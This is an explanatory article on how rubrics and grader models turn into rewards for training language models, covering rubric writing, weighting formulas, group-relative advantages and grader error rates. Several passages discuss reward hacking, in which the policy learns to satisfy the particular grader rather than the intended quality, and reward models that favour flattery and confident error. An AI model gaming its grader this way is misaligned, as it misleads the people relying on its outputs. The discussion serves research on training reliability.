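# Grading AI responses against rubrics, and revising the rubrics, in model training

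## How a rubric becomes a training signal

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging work. The term comes from education, where a rubric lists what examiners should look for in an answer and describes stronger and weaker performance on each point, to help different examiners give the same essay the same mark. Developers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, first used rubrics to test their models and then to train them. In training, one model writes a response, a second model marks it against a rubric, and the marks determine how the first model changes.

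The model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, and a second model, the grader, checks them against the rubric. Papers also call the grader a judge, verifier, critic or autorater. For each criterion the grader returns a verdict, usually "met" or "not met", and a formula combines the verdicts into a single number, the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with high rewards more probable and responses with low rewards less so.

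*The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, separates the rubric, which is the standard, from the grader, which applies it. The distinction matters because either can fail on its own. A thorough rubric does little good if the grader only skims the response before giving credit. If the rubric omits whatever is wrong with an answer, even an accurate grader will give that answer full marks.

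### Why developers use rubrics

Some tasks need no rubric because a program can check the response, for example by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running code against tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning models. Wolfe's reason is that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a neural network's score, so developers can train for longer without the process going wrong. The method doesn't cover tasks where no such check exists, such as writing a good reply to a worried patient or a well-judged research report.

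The older approach to such tasks is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score any response. This works wherever people have preferences, but the reasons for those preferences aren't written down, and the reward model can learn to reward any feature that happened to correlate with them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases as typical artefacts. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from OpenAI in which some annotators ranking responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting a fault like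 that often means relabelling old data or collecting new data, whereas a developer using a rubric can rewrite a line.

Gunjal and colleagues place rubrics between the two methods. They also show that a verifiable reward is formally a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion, a weight of 1 and a program that supplies the verdict. This is correct, but it makes rubrics look a little better than they are. Verifiable rewards are hard to exploit because a program supplies the verdict, and that protection is lost when a language model does so instead. Wolfe expects detailed rubrics to make a language model's verdicts more reliable and so lower the risk of exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) accept that rubrics are easier to read and control than a single overall score, but insist that the reward is still a proxy.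 Training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the particular grader applies it, which may differ from the quality the rubric's writer had in mind.

### From constitutions to rubrics

This line of work began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), which describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without any human labels on harmfulness. The researchers wrote 16 principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its own answer against a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and another model picked the better of each pair, again using a random principle. One principle asked for the answer that a "wise,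 ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers combined 182,831 of these machine choices with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a preference model, another name for a reward model, which then supplied the reward.

The principles therefore reached the policy indirectly, through one model's interpretation of them and a second model's imitation of that interpretation. Bai and colleagues also found that a policy trained for too long could become overly harsh, or could add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

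Mu and colleagues thought the principles were too general, because an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the AI model much discretion over what counts as harm. They broke the desired behaviour into small yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request in judgmental language". A grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. A linear formula, with weights fitted on synthetic comparisons, combines these probabilities into a number, which the training procedure adds to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The grader's estimates enter the reward directly, so the detail of the rules isn't lost in an intermediate preference model.

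The type of request determines which propositions count in a response's favour, so a refusal is right for some prompts and a fault for others. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. Part of that gap reflects how cautious the human-feedback model had become, since a baseline trained for helpfulness alone scored 95.8.

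The remaining step was to write criteria for individual prompts. Benchmark builders did this first. HealthBench pairs 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI then applied the idea to training. In their method, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and the grader's marks on those criteria become the reward. In their medical and scientific experiments, the best version of this method outperformed having a grader score each response directly on a ten-point scale.

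A constitution contains general principles that hold whatever the user asks, and a rubric contains criteria for a case or a class of cases. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution as a prior distribution over possible criteria, P(R), before anyone has seen a prompt, and a rubric as a draw from the distribution conditional on the prompt x, P(R|x). They use this notation to organise the field and do not claim that every system performs Bayesian inference. The notation is useful because it implies that constitutions and rubrics differ only in how specific they are, with rubrics for a whole domain, such as medicine, somewhere in between.

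When a user reports sudden chest pain, a grader applying a principle about avoiding harm has to work out that the main danger in a reply is false reassurance. A rubric written for this prompt can include that danger explicitly and give it a weight. The grader then has less to decide, but the grade depends more on whether the rubric's writer thought of everything.

### Three uses for the grades

The most direct use of a grade is as the reward in reinforcement learning. A developer can also turn grades into preference labels by marking the higher-graded of two responses as preferred. The developer can then use these labels to train a reward model, or to train the policy itself through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a numerical reward. Shan and Shao list RLCF, which grades responses against a checklist for each instruction, among the methods that use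 DPO.

Developers can also use grades to select training data. The policy generates many responses, and the developer keeps the good ones and trains the policy to reproduce them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, calls this procedure rejection sampling fine-tuning and describes keeping the responses with correct answers. Where there is no answer to check, developers could instead keep responses that reach a minimum rubric score.

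The harm from a wrong grade depends on how the grade is used. In selection, a grade that is too high adds a bad response to the examples the model learns from, which is worse than losing a good response to a grade that is too low. Preference labels depend only on the order of two responses, so an error that leaves the order unchanged does no harm. In reinforcement learning, the size of the error also matters, and the policy keeps producing new responses, so it has repeated chances to learn whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

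### Computing the reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that accommodates both virtues and faults. Each criterion k has a weight w<sub>k</sub>, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verdict g<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not. To get the reward R, add the weights of the positive criteria that hold, add the absolute weights of the negative criteria that do not hold, and divide by the sum of all the absolute weights:

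$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so prompts with long rubrics and prompts with short ones share a scale.

Suppose the rubric for the chest-pain prompt has four criteria: the response advises the user to get emergency help (weight 5), names warning signs (3), explains possible causes (2), and tells the user the pain is surely harmless (−4). The absolute weights add up to 14. The policy writes four responses.

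| Response | Emergency help (5) | Warning signs (3) | Possible causes (2) | "Surely harmless" (−4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| C | yes | no | no | no | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes | 5/14 = 0.36 |

Response C, for example, earns 5 points for the emergency advice and 4 for avoiding the false reassurance. Response D earns only 5 points in total, 3 and 2 for its information. An empty response would earn 4 points for avoiding the false reassurance, one fewer than D.

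Gunjal and colleagues use the same formula but phrase criteria about faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation"). Every weight is therefore positive, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric at once and asking for a single overall score, which did best in their experiments. Liu and colleagues observe that nobody can then see how much each criterion contributed, which makes a grading error harder to trace.

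### From reward to advantage

A reward of 9 out of 14 means little in isolation. It may be a poor result on an easy prompt and the best the policy can manage on a hard one. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures a response against some expectation for the same prompt. An established algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets the expectation from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls that network the "critic model", a name that invites confusion with the grader. DeepSeekMath introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network. The policy answers each prompt several times, 64 times in DeepSeekMath's own training and 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation.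 For response i with reward r<sub>i</sub>, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of responses in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

In the chest-pain group, the mean score is 10 points out of 14. Responses A, B, C and D differ from it by 4, 2, −1 and −5 points. The squares of these differences average 11.5, so the standard deviation is about 3.39 points. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.18, 0.59, −0.29 and −1.47. This calculation averages the squares by dividing their sum by four, the number of responses. Some software divides by one less than the number of responses, in this case three, which would shrink the advantages to 1.02, 0.51, −0.26 and −1.28. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the size of the group and the variety of its rewards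 among the things the estimate depends on.

The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. To limit the change, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability when that ratio gets too far from 1 (a token is a word or part of one). It also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training.

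In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the signal doesn't identify which sentence earned or lost the points. The update makes D's accurate list of warning signs less probable along with its false reassurance. It also makes C's sound advice to call for help less probable, because A and B gave that advice and more. If A opened with a compliment to the user, the compliment becomes more probable along with the medical advice. Over many prompts, these accidental effects should cancel out, unless the feature tends to occur in responses with high rewards.

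Only differences within the group affect the advantage. The formula above gives 4 points to every response except D, which offered reassurance. If it instead took 4 points from D and added none to the others, every total would be 4 lower, at 10, 8, 5 and 1, and the advantages would be the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make the algorithm discourage a minor fault more strongly than a serious one. If a later group has three responses like A and one like B, the rewards are 14, 14, 14 and 12, and the standard deviation falls to 0.87 points. The response like B, which omits only the possible causes, gets an advantage of −1.73, so the algorithm discourages it more strongly than it discouraged D for telling someone with chest pain not to worry. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the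 responses barely differ, and mentions a proposal to leave it out. The algorithm would then discourage D more strongly, because D is five points below its group's mean and the response like B is only one and a half points below. The textbook cautions that this change also weakens the signal from hard prompts on which a few responses succeed and the rest fail, and the model may have the most to learn from those prompts.

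When every response in a group earns the same reward, the differences are all zero and the rubric contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This is common. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that in one model, 600 steps into reinforcement learning, all eight responses received full credit in 41.2% of the groups. Other terms in the reward, such as a length penalty, can still differ in those groups, and they alone then set the direction of training.

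Because the comparison is relative, one wrong verdict changes the training signal for every response in the group. If the grader credits C with naming the warning signs when C only alludes to them, C's reward rises from 9 to 12 points and its advantage from −0.29 to 0.37. The update then reinforces C instead of discouraging it. A's advantage falls from 1.18 to 0.95. B's falls from 0.59 to 0.37, the same as C's, even though B did name the warning signs.

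## Writing the rubric and setting its weights

The chest-pain rubric came with four criteria and their weights already set. A developer starting from scratch has to decide who writes the criteria, what form they take, how many to include and how much each one counts. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever those decisions reward, even where nobody considered them carefully.

### Criteria written by experts

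OpenAI had 262 physicians write the criteria for HealthBench. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria. Some of HealthBench's conversations were synthetically generated, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to audit the AI summaries in Google's search results. In its two examples, a response gains 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The questions in the audit had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid. The grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether each criterion holds, and the score is the sum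 of the points for those that do, divided by the highest total available.

OpenAI checked this grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 60,896 judgments by 186 of the physicians, each on whether one response met one criterion. The grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 on these judgments. For each verdict, an F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it catches, and macro-F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met". The averaging matters because a grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians in 77% of judgments, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians measured against one another.

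GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would. That is a modest standard, since the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The check also used only the 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply across many conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. A developer could remove some disagreement by fixing the prompts before changing the rubric, although these flaws explain only about 3% of the variation.

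### Criteria generated from a reference answer

Physicians' time is expensive, and training needs rubrics for many thousands of prompts, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them. They required each rubric to rest on expert knowledge, to cover the different dimensions of quality (including common errors), and to mark which criteria matter most. A grader also had to be able to judge each item without outside information.

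To meet the first requirement without hiring experts, they gave the rubric-writing model a reference answer from an existing dataset. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones. The models labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum of seven.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents and recommends starting with about 150. The rubric awards 5 points for the formula and 5 for recommending "about 150". If the reference dose were wrong, training would teach the policy the wrong dose.

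When a reference answer contains little detail, the rubric-writing model has to supply more of the criteria itself. For a question about the solubility of boric acid, the reference is a single sentence, and the criterion that restates it is worth 5 of the 24 positive points. The model supplied the other criteria, including one worth 4 points that asks for an explanation of "immulcifiers", a misspelling copied from the question.

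Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for their main experiments, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. When they combined the grader's verdicts by formula, they used weights of 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. When the grader scored the whole rubric at once, it gave one overall score from 1 to 10. The baselines included the untrained model, its instruction-tuned version, and policies trained on a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, either directly or by comparison with the reference answer.

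The overall score based on the rubric, the more successful of the two methods, beat direct scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. GPT-4o-mini graded responses both in training and on HealthBench, so some of that gain could come from the policy learning what this grader scores highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but doesn't have this weakness, because answers are checked against a key.

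Another experiment used HealthBench's own prompts for training and 1,000 held-out ones for testing. This design can separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
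| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Comparing responses with a reference answer, without a rubric, recovers most of the gain over direct scoring. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses this baseline, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points. Turning the reference into a rubric adds about four points. The generated rubrics also did about as well as those written by physicians, so generating them could save money, at least on questions where a trustworthy reference exists.

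### Criteria from comparing two responses

When there is no reference answer, a developer can show the rubric-writing model a better and a worse response and ask what separates them. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this contrastive rubric generation in *OpenRubrics*. In the paper's example, a user asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". From this pair the model derives a hard rule, which restates the user's explicit request for a negative sentence, and principles, such as keeping the original meaning and intent while negating it. Both responses arguably satisfy the hard rule, so the principles are the useful part. They are hard to think of without seeing the rejected response.

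The same model then judges the pair again using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the original label. An 8-billion-parameter grader trained on the remaining data averaged 70.1 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the best existing grader of similar size. The filter tests whether a rubric reproduces the label, so a rubric that reproduces a biased label also passes. The labels for the science and medical prompts came from other reward models.

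In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare responses from stronger models with the policy's own, and turn what the policy left out into criteria. They also rewrite the prompts, because a question as broad as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any rubric to cover. On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of response quality, their full method raised a Qwen2.5-32B policy's score from 71.0 to 76.5. Writing the rubrics from the stronger responses alone gave a score of 71.1, so the comparison accounted for nearly all of the gain on that measure.

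Rewriting a question can also produce criteria that don't separate the responses. A model asked to narrow a question about safe testosterone levels rewrote it to ask about the figure in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled responses then failed all six criteria, which tested for details that none of them contained. When the researchers first extracted key points from the stronger models' answers and built a scenario around them, 10 of the 13 resulting criteria separated the responses.

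### Criteria extracted from a reward model

A developer who already has a reward model can try to write down what it rewards. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, or ARGO. It searches for the rubric that makes a fixed grader's preferences match those of the reward model as closely as possible:

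$$\min_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_R)\big]$$

R is the rubric. For a pair of responses to the same prompt, p is the reward model's probability that the first is better, and q<sub>R</sub> is the grader's probability when it applies R. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D<sub>KL</sub>, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more, and E is its average over all the pairs. Because the objective compares probabilities, a rubric scores badly if it leads the grader to assign a probability near 0 or 1 when the reward model's is near 0.5, even if both favor the same response.

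In each round of the search, a language model writes candidate rubrics. The grader applies each one to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones. Finally, a review of the earlier attempts goes into that model's instructions for the next round.

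The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (Population A) and the other on those of people who knew OpenAI's policies well (Population B). The best rubrics for Population A rewarded concrete output such as code and lists, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. They also rewarded accepting the user's premise and sounding confident, and penalised caution. Those for Population B penalised invented details and menus of options, and rewarded keeping refusals under 60 words. They also allowed a reply in the wrong language if it read naturally. Another reward model, for web pages, weighted appearance so far above function that it gave the higher score to a page with broken buttons.

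Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on Population A's preferences could amplify flattery and confident error. The rubrics only approximate the reward model, agreeing with it on roughly 76% of unseen pairs for Population A. The two populations also saw different prompts, which may explain some of the contrast between them. It is also unknown whether deleting an unwanted line from an extracted rubric would remove the habit from a policy trained on the edited version.

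The search also produced evidence about how to combine criteria. Early rubrics for Population B relied on gates and caps, which are rules that override the total. For example, an invented citation limited the overall score to 3 however good the rest was. Later rubrics dropped most of these rules, along with explicit weights, and left the grader to weigh the criteria. Agreement on unseen pairs rose. The researchers call the gates brittle and easy to misapply. But the rubrics were meant to match a reward model, which may let enough strengths outweigh a serious fault. If so, a rubric that imitates it doesn't need an absolute limit. A developer who wants dangerous advice to fail outright still has a reason to keep a cap, which this experiment couldn't test.

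### The form of the criteria

Prompt-specific criteria did better than general ones wherever these researchers compared them. Gunjal and colleagues tried using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and free of factual errors, and found that these missed what individual prompts required. For a shopping assistant, Zhang and colleagues measured helpfulness at 58.7 with general criteria and 67.6 with query-specific ones. Using both raised helpfulness only to 67.8, but adding the general criteria largely prevented the duplicate recommendations and invented product IDs that occurred with query-specific criteria alone. It is easy to forget a rule against inventing product IDs when writing criteria for a single query, such as one about running shoes.

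Most of these systems use binary verdicts. A scale can record partial success, but the grader must decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Splitting a broad criterion into several binary ones gives a graded total without that decision. Zhang and colleagues also recommend putting the knowledge needed for grading into the criterion. The grader only has to look for a statement if the criterion is "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", but it has to know the science if the criterion is "gives a scientifically accurate explanation". Agreement between graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), averaged 0.72 on criteria that supplied the knowledge and 0.61 on criteria that required the grader to have it. Only 59 of the 5,386 judgments were on criteria that required the grader to have the knowledge, so the difference is uncertain.

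Suppose the chest-pain rubric had contained one criterion worth 10 points: "The response gives safe, clear and suitably urgent advice." Two graders could read all three adjectives differently, and a policy may learn to satisfy the easiest one and collect credit for the whole. A developer could replace it with these:

| Separate criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an emergency number now | 5 |
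| Tells the user not to drive themselves to hospital | 2 |
| Puts the emergency advice before any discussion of causes | 2 |
| Explains every medical term it uses | 1 |
| Says the pain is surely harmless | −4 |

A grader can check each line against the text, and the developer can see which lines lost points. But the original covered any unsafe advice, including a dangerous drug recommendation that the new list doesn't mention. It also required a response to meet all its conditions together. A response that recommends calling an ambulance in its last line, after five paragraphs on muscle strain, now earns 8 of the 10 points, and a strict grader could have failed it under the original wording. The phrase "suitably urgent" also let graders consider context. If the developer reuses the list for a user who says that paramedics have arrived, the first line penalises a sensible reply. Keeping a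 general safety criterion beside the specific ones restores some of what was lost, but graders will apply it inconsistently.

Clearer wording may also help less than hoped. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more on criteria with more evaluative language, but their model of wording and length explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

The last line of the table is a penalty, and penalties catch faults that criteria rewarding good qualities can miss. Agnoli and colleagues looked at cases where HealthBench's physicians had anticipated a specific false or harmful claim, and found that 22.2% of Google's summaries contained such content. But when Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their generated rubrics, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. Their explanation is that a model writing a rubric struggles to predict which mistakes another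 model will make.

Confusion over wording may have contributed. The pitfall in the published medical example describes a fault (it begins "Does not mention the risks"), while the one in the science example describes avoiding a fault (it begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume"). Both carry a weight of −1, so any formula that treats them alike scores one of them backwards. According to the paper, training rewarded responses for satisfying a pitfall criterion. That suits the science wording, but with the medical wording it would reward leaving out the risks, unless the researchers rephrased the criterion first.

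### When a rubric makes the grader worse

Adding criteria can make a grader less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested how often graders picked the better response in 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% of the time with one it wrote from the prompt alone. They attribute the drop to generic criteria that add noise or distract the grader.

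Recursive rubric decomposition starts by showing the rubric-writing model eight sample responses. If more than two of them satisfy a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones, on the reasoning that a criterion most responses meet is too coarse to tell them apart. One filter then removes criteria that overlap with existing ones, and another removes criteria that favour a response from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

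| Rubric | GPT-4o as grader | Llama 3.1 405B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Decomposed and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Decomposed and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 64.8% |

For GPT-4o, most of the recovery came from seeing sample responses. For Llama, a rubric was better than none only when the decomposition and filtering were added too. Accuracy also depended heavily on which models wrote the samples. With GPT-4o as the grader, it was 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o and 73.3% when half came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

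These results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose rubrics improved on direct scoring even without a reference answer. The tasks may explain the difference, since a list of topics to cover is a reasonable guide for grading a medical reply but of little use in finding the error in a proof.

The filter that treats GPT-4o's responses as better than the weaker model's can discard good criteria. If GPT-4o's responses are usually longer, the filter treats a criterion that rewards brevity as misaligned and discards it. It likewise discards criteria that penalize any other fault more common in the stronger model.

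### Setting the weights

Training results provide only weak support for giving important criteria more points. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the policy's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

One problem with assigned points is double counting. If three criteria all reward detail in slightly different words, detail counts three times. Shen and colleagues make this precise with an upper limit on how often a weighted rubric picks the wrong response. The limit falls as the following ratio rises:

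$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Here w is the list of weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion's verdict tends to favour the better response, and Σ records how large the criteria's errors are and how far they move together. Suppose m criteria are equally informative, with equal weights and errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The ratio becomes

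$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the criteria's errors are independent (ρ = 0), ten criteria give ten times the ratio that one criterion gives. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria give only 1.8 times the ratio, and adding more criteria cannot raise this above 2 times. Shen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights to offset the correlations, which they can estimate without human labels. The last row of the table above shows the result of this adjustment.

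Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, offers another way to set the weights. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria as exam questions and the response as the candidate. Response i has an unknown quality z<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it meets criterion j is

$$P_{ij} = F\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

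where F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty b<sub>j</sub> is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a<sub>j</sub> sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of z<sub>i</sub> that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, after allowing for a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

The reason for weighting criteria by discrimination is easiest to see when F is the logistic curve, 1/(1+e<sup>−u</sup>), where u is the expression in brackets. Two criteria might both have difficulty 0, one with discrimination 2 and the other with 0.2. A good response (z = 1) passes the first 88% of the time and a poor one (z = −1) 12%, so the good response is about 7.4 times as likely to pass. On the second, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the good response is only 1.2 times as likely to pass. Equal points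 would count the two passes the same, although the second gives almost no information about quality. Under the logistic curve, the theory ranks responses by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they meet.

Yazdani and colleagues instead use the cumulative normal curve, which lets difficulty affect the ranking too. They show that with this curve, if criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights is the most informative at every level of response quality. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and they refit it on new verdicts as the policy improves.

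The method can also reduce the amount of grading. In their trials, the researchers found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. By choosing the most informative criteria as they went, they judged only half of each rubric and still came within 0.1 points of ordinary training on the full rubric.

But a criterion can be important even if meeting it barely predicts general quality. In the chest-pain example, response D named the warning signs and explained the causes, but also told the user the pain was surely harmless. If responses that give false reassurance are often detailed, avoiding it will correlate only weakly with meeting the other criteria. The criterion's fitted discrimination will then be low, and the most dangerous fault in the rubric will have little influence on the reward. Yazdani and colleagues restrict their method to rubrics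 whose criteria all become more likely to be met as a single shared quality rises, and suggest modeling several separate qualities for rubrics with trade-offs. Their model also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, but they found that verdicts on similarly worded criteria were still correlated.

The gains in training are also uneven. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than with fixed point values, averaged over four datasets. The method did 0.2 percentage points worse than fixed values on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 percentage points better on Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had one training run.

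## Choosing the grader and measuring its errors

Every weighting method above uses the grader's verdicts, so wrong verdicts distort the weights as well as the rewards. Before training, a developer needs to know how often a candidate grader is wrong, in which direction, and on what kinds of response.

### Comparing a grader with trusted verdicts

To check a candidate grader, the developer needs a sample of responses with verdicts they already trust, from human experts or stronger models. The candidate marks the same responses against the same rubrics, and its agreement is the share of its verdicts that match the trusted ones. A mismatch is false credit if the grader marks an unmet criterion as met, and missed credit if it marks a met criterion as unmet.

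Mahmoud and colleagues ran this check on seven candidate graders. They collected responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they planned to train, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts. The majority vote of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the trusted verdict. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False credit: medicine | False credit: science | Missed credit: medicine | Missed credit: science |
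|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

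The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B as their strong training grader and GPT-4o-mini as their weak one. They note that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run, which is partly why developers still train with weak graders. The cost adds up because reinforcement learning may need thousands of graded responses for each update.

A grader's agreement rate doesn't show whether it errs by giving false credit or by withholding credit a response deserves. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B agree with the panel about equally often in medicine, but GPT-5-mini gives false credit more often and withholds deserved credit less often. Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never withholds deserved credit, but more than a third of all its medical verdicts are false credit.

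How often a grader passes a criterion that the response fails depends on how many criteria the responses really meet. If they meet 30%, then 70 of every 100 verdicts should be "not met", and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 37.1 false credits per 100 verdicts, passes 53% of the failed criteria. The same calculation gives 15% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for GPT-OSS-120B. A grader that always answered "not met" would agree with the panel on 70% of verdicts, more than Qwen3-30B-A3B does.

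### What false credit looks like

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at why graders gave false credit, using 53,447 cases from their training runs in which the training grader gave credit and all three panel members withheld it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each case, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into types.

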